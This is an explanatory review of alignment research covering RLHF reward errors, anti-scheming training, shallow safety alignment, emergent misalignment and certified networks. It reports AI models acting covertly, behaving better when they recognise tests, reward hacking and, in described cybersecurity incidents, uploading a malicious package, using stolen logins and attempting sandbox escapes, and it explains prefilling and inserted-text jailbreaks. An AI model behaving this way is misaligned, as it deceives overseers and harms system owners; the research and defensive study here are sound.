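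The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and linear models on fixed features. Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked whether the reward models that ranked responses more accurately improved the language models more. Accuracy measures that ignored probably harmless errors usually predicted improvement better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative, so a reward model's test score is a poor guide to what training on it will produce.

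### Alignment collapse when developers retrain the reward model

The obvious remedy for a rare error is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, as many developers do in iterative RLHF. Once the policy writes the false report often, raters will see it and the reward model can learn to give it a low score. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can still go wrong, because changing the policy also changes the data for the next reward model.

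Suppose the coding model writes reports of $y$ pages, and their true value is $2y-y^2$. The value peaks at 1 for a one-page report and drops to 0 at two pages, where the details obscure the failed test. The reward model can only represent rewards proportional to length, of the form $\phi y$. After each small update, the developer retrains the reward model on ratings of the current reports, which gives $\phi=2-y$. The learned reward for reports of the current length then equals their true value. But the policy gradient is calculated with $\phi$ held fixed, so training lengthens the reports as long as $\phi$ is positive. They grow to two pages, where their true value is 0.

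Let $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$ be the reward that a policy with parameters $\theta$ earns from the reward model $\phi^*(\theta)$ retrained on its outputs. Its gradient has two terms,

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

Standard iterative RLHF uses only the first term. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the parameter-steering term. Without it, the policy can exploit the reward model's errors and retraining can reinforce them, which they call alignment collapse. In the example, the first term is $2-y$ and the steering term is $-y$. Their sum, $2-2y$, is zero at one page, so training with both terms stops at the best length.

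Computing the exact steering term is impractical for a large reward model. Gauthier and colleagues approximate it with a correction that lowers the score of responses the reward model overrates and raises the score of those it underrates. In small simulations where the true reward was known, standard training approached the best policy and then drifted away, while training with the correction converged to it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, as in the example.

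The evidence from language models is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with and without the correction and had another model compare the answers to 817 questions. The corrected version won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But this correction used the same source of preferences that stood in for the true reward, and a real developer would not have access to that source when choosing responses. A version without that access won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. Both models in each comparison had been trained, so the results don't show that standard training made the model worse than it was at the start. The theory also assumes a strongly convex loss for the reward model, which a large neural network doesn't have.

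### Ten alignment failures and tests outside the training benchmarks

Two datasets with the same purpose can have quite different effects on how a model behaves in tests that differ from the training data. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used an AI agent to generate training data against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. After SFT on this data, the sycophancy rate of Qwen-2.5-7B on an outside benchmark fell from 68% to 42%. Training with the same settings on an earlier published dataset against sycophancy made the model more sycophantic on the new tests than it was before training.

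*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a much broader test, done in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 searched for methods to reduce ten failures, one at a time, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. They never saw the benchmark questions and didn't know that each failure had one further, held-out benchmark.

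| Failure | What counts as a failure | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | SYCON-Bench, with false premises and repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | StrongREJECT, with an unseen type of jailbreak |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | InjecAgent, where the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | MACHIAVELLI, with new text games |
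| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | DeceptionBench, with new incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Claims that a given source doesn't support | SummEdits, on the accuracy of summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | WinoBias occupations, in two-person scenes |
| Privacy violation | Misusing personal information | PrivaCI-Bench, with cases under EU data protection law |
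| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | MACHIAVELLI, with rewards that conflict with ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | SciQ, with science questions |

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks the agents worked on. On the held-out benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If training had no effect on these benchmarks, all ten would improve by luck about once in a thousand times.

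Chen and colleagues also tested the trained models with Petri, an auditing tool that uses another AI model to invent scenarios and hold conversations of up to five turns with the model being tested. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and length of conversation. The team also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The variety of the benchmarks seems to have mattered, since methods optimised against only one did not generalise.

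Some held-out benchmarks are closely related to those used in the search. For power seeking, for example, both came from the same collection of games. The check for lost capabilities was also coarse, typically missing drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues add that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for behaviour in real use, that the study covers only failures people can already measure, and that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

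In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% in a Petri audit, close to the released version's 72%. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so this result doesn't show that the training generalises to a different kind of test.

### Anti-scheming training and evaluation awareness

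A test is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. The researchers counted covert actions as a measurable stand-in for scheming. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against such actions before acting.

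| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's Chat Deception test | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two rows come from 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers built separately from the training environments. The roughly thirtyfold reduction in these rows shows generalisation to new tests. The last row comes from conversations that resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT, where deception fell only by about half. OpenAI warns against comparing the figures directly because the methods differ, and it does not fully know why this last reduction was smaller.

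Evaluation awareness may be part of the reason. After training, the models more often recognised that they were being tested, and ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities had the same effect. To check whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, and less common when they added such thoughts.

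A calculation with invented recognition rates shows how much of the improvement could come from the model recognising tests more often. If the original o3 recognised 20% of the tests and never acted covertly in those, it must have acted covertly in 16.25% of the others to produce the measured 13%. If training changed only its ability to recognise tests, it would have to recognise 97.5% of them for the overall rate to fall to 0.4%. If it recognised 60% after training, the same overall rate would mean that it acted covertly in 1% of the tests it did not recognise. Most of the improvement would then be real, but the overall 0.4% would still understate the rate in real use.

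OpenAI also points out that a model that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it look the same from the outside. Both models fit the training data, and a test can tell them apart only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. The researchers therefore also read the models' reasoning, which works only if that reasoning reflects what drives the models' actions.

### What training and audits did before the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

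In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and also criticises the models for pursuing their tasks recklessly.

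Some training appears to reduce biased reasoning. The best evidence comes from two runs that continued from the same partly trained version of Mythos 5. One produced the released model, and the other included more alignment environments, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. A grader scored the severity of biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the common starting point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the run with more alignment environments. Newer models also scored better than older ones, although nobody had been tracking this behaviour during their training.

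The trend is less clear for harmful actions. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted systems, and counted how often each model did something severely harmful.

| Model | Runs with severe harm |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
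| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are much better than Mythos 5, but no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on this test. Progress is clearer on attempts to escape a sandbox, the restricted environment in which a model runs. The rate of attempts was 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1.

Nothing in the audits before release suggested misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The audits also did not settle which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release, only one of which had been trained on early alignment environments. The version trained without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable,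 and now considers removing the environments a mistake.

Small changes to a situation can also have large effects. Anthropic replayed a moment from another incident, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the original situation, the model went on to interact with the real system in 69% of runs. The rate was 67% with added evidence that the company was real, and 23% with a notice that access was not permitted. It fell to 0% with an explicit instruction from the operator, so an audit that included such an instruction would have missed the behaviour.

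### Measured propensity and its limits

These rates estimate propensity, the probability that a model behaves in a certain way in situations drawn from a particular distribution. They are good enough for many comparisons. For example, Mythos 5's rate of 82% comes from 150 runs, so the sampling error is about six percentage points either way, and the difference from Mythos 5.1 is too large to be chance. But an automated auditor created the scenarios and tried to provoke harmful actions, so the rates don't carry over directly to ordinary use.

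A high rate of severe harm in rare situations also barely changes the average rate. If one session in ten million resembled the impossible exercise, an 82% rate in those sessions would add less than one in ten million to the average, so a guarantee about the average could still hold.

Clean test results are weak evidence that very rare failures are absent. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million independent runs without a failure. Choosing the model that tests best weakens the evidence further. If a developer tries 150 training methods, each producing a model with a true failure rate of 2%, and tests each model on 200 prompts, there is a 93% chance that at least one passes every prompt. A fresh test of the selected model, like the one Chen and colleagues ran with Petri, would correct for this. However, even three million clean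 runs would not expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

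## How deep safety training reaches and whether it survives later training

Safety training can make a model refuse reliably while changing little beyond the opening words of its responses. In 2025 Qi and colleagues compared language models before and after safety training and found that their next-token probabilities differed mainly over the first few tokens. Researchers call this shallow alignment. It leaves models vulnerable to prefilling, where someone supplies the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues it. Several groups also suspect that shallow alignment makes good behaviour easier to lose in later training.

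### Why the gradient concentrates on words that decide the harm

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, traces the effect to the gradient. Let $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ be a number from 0 to 1 that rates a complete response. For a fixed prompt, training minimises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $w$ sets the weight on avoiding harm. After the first $t$ tokens, let $h_t$ be the harm to expect if the model finishes the response itself. Then

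$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t-h_{t-1},\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The derivation starts from the policy gradient, with harm in place of reward. Since $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is a sum over tokens, position $t$ contributes the average of $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ times the gradient of that token's log-probability (its score). Averaging over everything the model might write after position $t$ replaces $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ with $h_t$. Subtracting $h_{t-1}$ from $h_t$ doesn't change the result, because $h_{t-1}$ is already fixed when the model chooses $y_t$ and the score averages to zero. So a position contributes to the gradient only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the expected harm.

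Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with "Sorry" or "Sure", each with probability 50%. After "Sorry", 1% of responses are harmful. After "Sure", the model has a 0.1% chance of writing "However" next. Responses that begin with "Sure" are harmful 10% of the time if "However" follows and 90% of the time otherwise. If each choice has its own logit, the gradient of the probability of harm is about 0.22 for the first word and about 0.0004 for "However", which is about 560 times smaller. The second gradient shrinks further as training makes "Sure" rarer, falling to 0.000008 when "Sure" has a probability of 1%. Training therefore teaches a model that begins with "Sorry" very little about how to stop after "Sure". This is the coverage problem again, since the model rarely writes "Sure" and even more rarely follows it with "However".

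Young calls the average of $(h_t-h_{t-1})^2$ the harm information $I_t$ at position $t$. The sum of $I_t$ over all positions is the variance of the harm. In the example, the first word accounts for 80% of this variance and the choice of "However" for 0.1%. The gradient from position $t$ has length at most $\sqrt{I_tF}$, where $F$ bounds the average squared length of the score. If $w$ is small and each position has its own parameters, the trained model's KL divergence from the base model at position $t$ is at most of order $w^2I_t$. This would explain why Qi and colleagues found most of the divergence at the start.

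If the first $k$ tokens fully determine the harm score, the gradient is exactly zero at every later position. But a language model gives every continuation some probability, so this holds only if the score ignores everything after token $k$. Such a score would count a response as harmless if it opened with an apology and then gave dangerous instructions. With a sensible score, the gradient at later positions is small but not zero.

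A better optimiser would not help. If the model class is unrestricted, the best model is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{-w\,\mathrm{Harm}(y)}.$$

Once the text so far determines the harm, the exponential factor is the same for every continuation and cancels, so $\pi^*$ continues exactly as the base model would. DPO has the same optimum when the data are unlimited and the model class can express the reward. Young concludes that deeper alignment requires a different objective.

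Real transformers use the same parameters at every position, so training on the openings of responses also changes how the model chooses later words. Young proves that these side effects are uncorrelated with harm once earlier words have determined how harmful the response will be. This is true almost by definition, because the harm is then a constant and nothing correlates with a constant. Young's more useful prediction is that a trained model recovers from a harmful opening about as often as the base model does, which a developer could measure directly.

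### A penalty for failing to recover

The proposed new objective adds partial responses from a set of attacks. At each position $t$, it penalises the model by $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ times the probability that the next token is not a recovery token such as "Sorry". Here $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a $\gamma$ below 1 weakens it at later positions. Where the harm is already settled, the best probability $p_t$ of a recovery token satisfies

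$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\mu\gamma^{t-1},$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's probability. With $p_0=0.1\%$, $\mu=10$ and $\gamma=1$, the chance of recovery rises to 96% at every position. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is only 4% at position 100. If the base model recovers once in a million times, even $\gamma=1$ raises this to just 2%.

The formula gives a guarantee for every opening in the attack set, provided that training can adjust the probabilities after each opening independently, which may not be possible in a real network. The formula also weights the penalty and the KL cost equally at each opening, although the objective averages the penalty over attacks and the KL cost over the model's own responses. For openings that are common in attacks but rare in the model's own writing, the true optimum would recover more often than the formula predicts. More importantly, the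 guarantee covers only a single token, and one of Young's example recovery tokens, "I", can also begin a harmful sentence.

### Autoregressive consistency

Young's argument is about training on a harm score. SFT seems different, because a demonstrated refusal supplies a target for every token. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that SFT and DPO are shallow for another reason. After "I cannot help with", even a model without safety training will usually complete the refusal. They call this tendency to continue a response the way it began autoregressive consistency. Formally, for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a position after which the base model gives each next token of the training responses a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. Because these tokens are already almost certain, they contribute little to the gradient.

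Their theorem covers a fixed number of gradient descent steps on the SFT or DPO loss. It assumes bounds on the loss gradient and on how fast the logits and probabilities at late positions change with the parameters. If the step size is small enough, the probabilities at late positions stay within a chosen distance of the base model's.

Much of the result follows from the step-size condition, which limits the total distance the parameters can travel, however many steps there are. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and an allowed change of 0.1, the odds between any two tokens can change by a factor of at most 1.6 at every position where the same bound on the logits holds. Turning "Sure" into a reliable "Sorry" requires a far larger change, which is possible under this condition only if the opening words respond much more strongly to the parameters. Lyu and colleagues assume that training on the opening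 succeeds and prove only that later positions change little.

The assumption is also stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. On 256 harmful requests, the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token of a prepared response rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to about 0.5. The proof's bound on how sensitive the probabilities are is informative only when the next token's probability is above 0.875. At 0.5, SFT still pushes a token's logit about half as hard as it would if the token were very improbable. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the measurement as support for a soft version of the assumption.

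Their account does predict that a model can fail even after it has begun to refuse. If a model tends to continue whatever it has just written, a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal should make it produce more harmful text. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting refusals at random points and inserting the beginning of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it then continued harmfully in more than 75% of cases. So a refusal at the start doesn't guarantee a harmless continuation of every text a model might be given, even if it usually leads to one when the model writes the whole text itself.

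Their remedy resembles adversarial training. For each harmful request, they try inserting a harmful passage at 32 random positions in a refusal, find the position where the current model is most likely to continue the harmful text, and train the model to refuse from there. They compared this with ordinary SFT on refusals and with Qi and colleagues' method, which trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat responded harmfully when the attacker supplied 25 or 100 tokens.

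| Training | Inserted, 25 tokens | Inserted, 100 tokens | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Refusals from the worst position | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

The new method defends much better against inserted passages but no better against harmful openings. It also reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string to the prompt, from 34.5% to 2.5%. That reduction is relative to the original chat model, so some of it may come from extra safety training of any kind.

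### Suppressing a bad behaviour and bringing it back

If shallow training is also fragile, practice in recovering should make good behaviour last longer. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two kinds of model trained to misbehave for the experiment.

The first model cheats on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contains a planted hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher gave E as the answer, the model picks that option. Without a hint it answers normally. The second model has no identifiable trigger. He and colleagues trained it only to write insecure code, after which it gave harmful responses to unrelated questions, a side effect known as emergent misalignment.

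He and colleagues tried three standard ways of suppressing the behaviour: SFT on good responses; group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward; and gradient ascent, which raises the loss on examples of the bad behaviour. They trained the cheating model on 1,000 questions with hints and honest solutions. No such targeted data exist for the other model, so they used 500 general safety examples.

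They also tested two methods that train the model to recover from a bad start. Prefix-SFT uses demonstrations of how to correct a response that has started badly. Their own method, PEARL, is a version of GRPO that starts some responses at a random point in a bad one and rewards the model only for what it writes next. Because PEARL compares continuations from the same starting point, it produces a gradient at later positions that ordinary sampling would rarely reach.

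After suppression, the models were trained further in two ways. Targeted reactivation used the kind of data that had caused the bad behaviour, while benign reactivation used 6,000 worked reasoning problems. The table shows how often a hint made GPT-OSS-20B switch from a correct answer to the planted one. The rate was 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% just before suppression.

| Method | After suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
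|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Gradient ascent left the rate at 44.7%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, it reduced the rate to 0.6%, but accuracy on questions with hints fell to 0.7%, so the model almost never gave either the planted answer or the right one. It still answered 39.5% of the questions without hints correctly, down from 46.8% before suppression.

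PEARL did best on GPT-OSS-20B, but training on 2,000 examples still undid much of its effect. The effect of Prefix-SFT lasted no longer than that of SFT, so demonstrations of recovery alone did not make the effect last longer. The benign training nearly doubled the cheating rate after SFT or GRPO, but the rate stayed well below the original model's. The original model also followed hints fairly often.

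Results on Qwen3-4B were different. SFT and PEARL both had a cheating rate of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but SFT had the lower rate after 2,000. GRPO alone failed completely, leaving a rate of 74.8%, probably because too few sampled responses were honest. Adding a short SFT phase before GRPO brought the rate down to 1.3% but reduced accuracy somewhat. Training on the reasoning problems then lowered the GRPO-only model's rate to 5.2%, although the problems contain nothing about hints. Benign training evidently removes the cheating in this model, so it is a weak test of whether suppression lasts.

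In He and colleagues' test of eight open-ended questions, the GPT-OSS-20B model without a trigger gave misaligned responses 29.5% of the time before suppression.

| Method | After suppression | After 18,000 insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO after a short SFT phase | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after a short SFT phase | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, 24 samples per prompt | 0.5% | 1.5% |
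| PEARL, 24 samples per prompt | 0.13% | 0.12% |

PEARL was again the most durable. The last two rows compare it with GRPO at the same number of samples, and the absolute gap there is small. With 800 responses per test, 1.5% is 12 responses and 0.12% is one. Two measurements of GRPO after SFT, taken before any reactivation, gave 3.15% and 0.75%, so small differences in starting rates mean little. The AI model that judged the responses had also provided the rewards, but PEARL kept its lead when other models judged them. Benign training did not bring the misconduct back under any of the methods tested.

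An identifiable trigger lets a developer write training data for exactly the inputs that matter, which may be why the effect of plain SFT lasted longest on Qwen3-4B. The trigger also makes the behaviour easy to restore with targeted data. This is consistent with Im and Li's experiments with reversed labels, in which clearer separation made training faster in either direction. But He and colleagues did not measure separation in the hidden states, and their two cases differ in other respects. The cheating examples demonstrate the behaviour that the test measures, whereas training on insecure code causes harmful answers only as a side effect. The lower rates in the second table therefore don't show that diffuse misconduct is easier to remove permanently.

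### When emergent misalignment appears

Emergent misalignment threatens any earlier safety training, because the developer of a later version may test only the narrow skill being taught. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied how common it is and when it appears. They trained 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, in two runs per model, and separately on secure code. A run counted as affected if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure version on 240 sentence completions about topics such as deception, power and harm. This comparison leaves out any damage that training on secure code also causes.

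Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were affected in both runs, and three other models were affected in one. The effect was generally larger in larger models. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both have more than 200 billion parameters, so experiments on small models could make the problem look rarer than it is.

In the seven affected runs, the misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, when its alignment score had not yet dropped significantly. Across the seven runs, the last version of the model without a significant drop had also learned 93% of the task on average. Early stopping kept at least 90% of the task performance in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

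Early stopping works only if a test detects the problem in time. A version without a significant drop in alignment may still have a small one. In Qwen3-235B, early stopping only made the misalignment less visible. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version behaved much like the fully trained one. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1, however, did no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code.

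Early stopping also fails when the new task is close to the behaviour the developer wants to preserve. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models did worse on the alignment benchmark. On average the drop appeared when they had learned 39% of the task, and stopping before it never preserved 90% of the task performance. This is partly because the benchmark's questions are about safety and harm, so bad medical advice is close to what it measures. Truthfulness on a separate benchmark also declined in 13 of the runs on code. Early stopping prevented this in 11 of them, but in the other two the decline began when the models had learned 6% of the task or less.

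OpenAI doesn't let customers choose among versions of GPT-4o saved during training, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI

Small amounts of fine-tuning can undo safety training, so a developer might hope that behaviour learned in pretraining would be harder to undo. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the texts about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

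Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, the model trained on filtered text 31%, and the model whose training text included stories about well-behaved AI 9%. On scenarios taken from a textbook, which the stories did not cover, adding the stories reduced the rate from 40% to 6%.

The difference survived the same SFT and DPO training. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rate was 34% after ordinary pretraining and 9% after pretraining with the stories. Adding the stories only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked almost as well as including them throughout.

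Yet none of this prevented emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. Each dataset made every model broadly misaligned, and no type of pretraining was consistently better than the others.

Tice and colleagues did not test why. Pretraining may have changed which character the model plays by default but left it able to play a bad one, which fine-tuning then made more likely. This would fit Wolf and colleagues' picture of a model as a mixture of good and bad components. The bad component would not have to come from stories about AI, because the filtered model saw very few of them and was just as vulnerable. The negative result also agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that medical advice affects models of every size they tried. But these are small models, and Tice and colleagues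 had the resources for only one pretraining run of each kind.

### Why harmless fine-tuning can undo alignment

Fine-tuning on harmless data such as maths problems can also weaken refusals. A common argument is that this should hardly ever happen. If 1,000 of a model's seven billion parameter directions matter for safety, a random update has only about one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

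Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show how this argument can fail even if the first update avoids the sensitive directions entirely. They measure the loss of alignment by the average KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one on safety prompts. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, this is about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each direction affects the response probabilities. Their theory has three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition.

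- A few directions have a high curvature, of at least $\lambda$, in $F$.
- The first gradient of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in these directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them.

Let $g$ be the first gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. With infinitely small steps, the parameters start with velocity $-g$ and acceleration $Hg$. If the part of $Hg$ in the sensitive directions has length $c$, the parameters drift about $ct^2/2$ in those directions by time $t$. The loss of alignment is then at least about

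$$\tfrac12\lambda\Big(\frac{ct^2}{2}\Big)^2=\frac{\lambda c^2t^4}{8}.$$

In a toy example, a model has a skill parameter $a$ and a safety parameter $b$, both starting at 0. The fine-tuning loss is $-a-0.1ab$ and the loss of alignment is $50b^2$. The gradient with respect to $b$ is zero at first, but as $a$ grows, training pushes $b$ up too. The loss of alignment is 0.13 at time 1 and 2.0 at time 2. A developer who tested the model early might see almost no change and continue fine-tuning for too long.

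The fourth-power law assumes that the original model's responses match the developer's specification exactly, though Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions are enough. It also holds only early in training, when the quadratic approximation is still good. Their claim that degradation is inevitable depends on $c$ being positive, and $c$ would have to be measured for each task.

They also argue that methods which keep updates out of the sensitive directions address only the start of the problem. That doesn't follow from the theorem if a developer applies the restriction at every step. In the example, holding $b$ at zero throughout prevents the loss completely. In a real model, such a method could still fail if the developer identifies the wrong directions or if the sensitive directions change during training.

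Earlier work attributed the loss of safety behaviour after fine-tuning to a few training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that such examples are sufficient to cause a collapse but not necessary. It also finds that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the late layers that turn this representation into a refusal. This would fit with shallow alignment, since a small change near the output could be enough to replace a refusal with an answer.

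Conversely, if the average KL divergence on a set of safety prompts is $\delta$, a standard inequality guarantees that the rate of bad responses on those prompts rises by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. To guarantee a rise of at most one percentage point this way, a developer must keep $\delta$ below 0.0002. For responses of 200 tokens, that is an average divergence of one millionth per token, which leaves little room for change on those prompts. The guarantee doesn't extend to prompts from a different distribution.

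### Which kinds of later training the evidence covers

Nearly all the later training in these experiments is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The largest reactivation run used 18,000 examples, and the durability tests used models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues also applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), but they note that they did not study reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, which is now common at leading AI companies. None of these groups tracked a safety behaviour through a long series of different updates.

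The evidence is therefore most useful to a developer who releases a model that others will fine-tune on a modest dataset. It is less useful to a company that trains its coding model to be honest and later uses reinforcement learning to make it faster. The later training could reward reports that hide failed tests, and it could run for far longer than any of these experiments. The company would have to test for honesty again, although tests based only on inputs and outputs cannot certify a model after an update.

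## Small networks trained together with a proof of safety

For some physical systems, engineers can train a small network until they obtain a certificate, a checkable proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. They can repeat the proof after every update. Robots and pendulums suit this approach because a few numbers, such as position and speed, describe their state, and known equations describe how it changes. Engineers also define the region of unsafe states in advance, such as the space an obstacle occupies.

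### Bounding the output on a whole range of inputs

Interval bound propagation passes a range of inputs through a network and computes, at each step, limits that the true values cannot exceed. Take

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1. On this range $f(x)=x+1$, so the true values run from 1 to 2. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and then subtracts.

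| Input range | First term | Second term | Bound on $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2.5 |

The bounds in the first row are correct but too loose to prove that $f$ is at most 2.5. The upper bound combines the first term's value at $x=1$ with the second term's value at $x=0$, but $x$ can't be both at once. Splitting the range of $x$ at 0.5 proves the claim, because the upper bound on each half is at most 2.5.

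With $N$ equal pieces, the upper limit is $2+1/N$, so proving that $f$ is at most 2.01 takes 100 pieces. For a function of ten inputs, 100 pieces along each input would make $10^{20}$ pieces in total.

### A loss that is zero only if the proof holds

A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of a system's state that satisfies three conditions.

- $B$ is positive at every unsafe state.
- $B$ is zero or negative at every starting state.
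- Wherever $B$ is zero, the system's motion makes it decrease.

To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to cross from $B\le0$ to $B>0$, which the third condition rules out. In a neural barrier certificate, $B$ is a neural network that serves only as the proof of safety. It doesn't control the system, whose equations are fixed.

Earlier tools trained $B$ on sample states, ran a separate verifier and started again if the verifier found a counterexample. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, put the verification into the loss,

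$$L=\max(0,\epsilon-\ell_U)+\max(0,u_I)+\sum_i\max(0,\epsilon+u_i).$$

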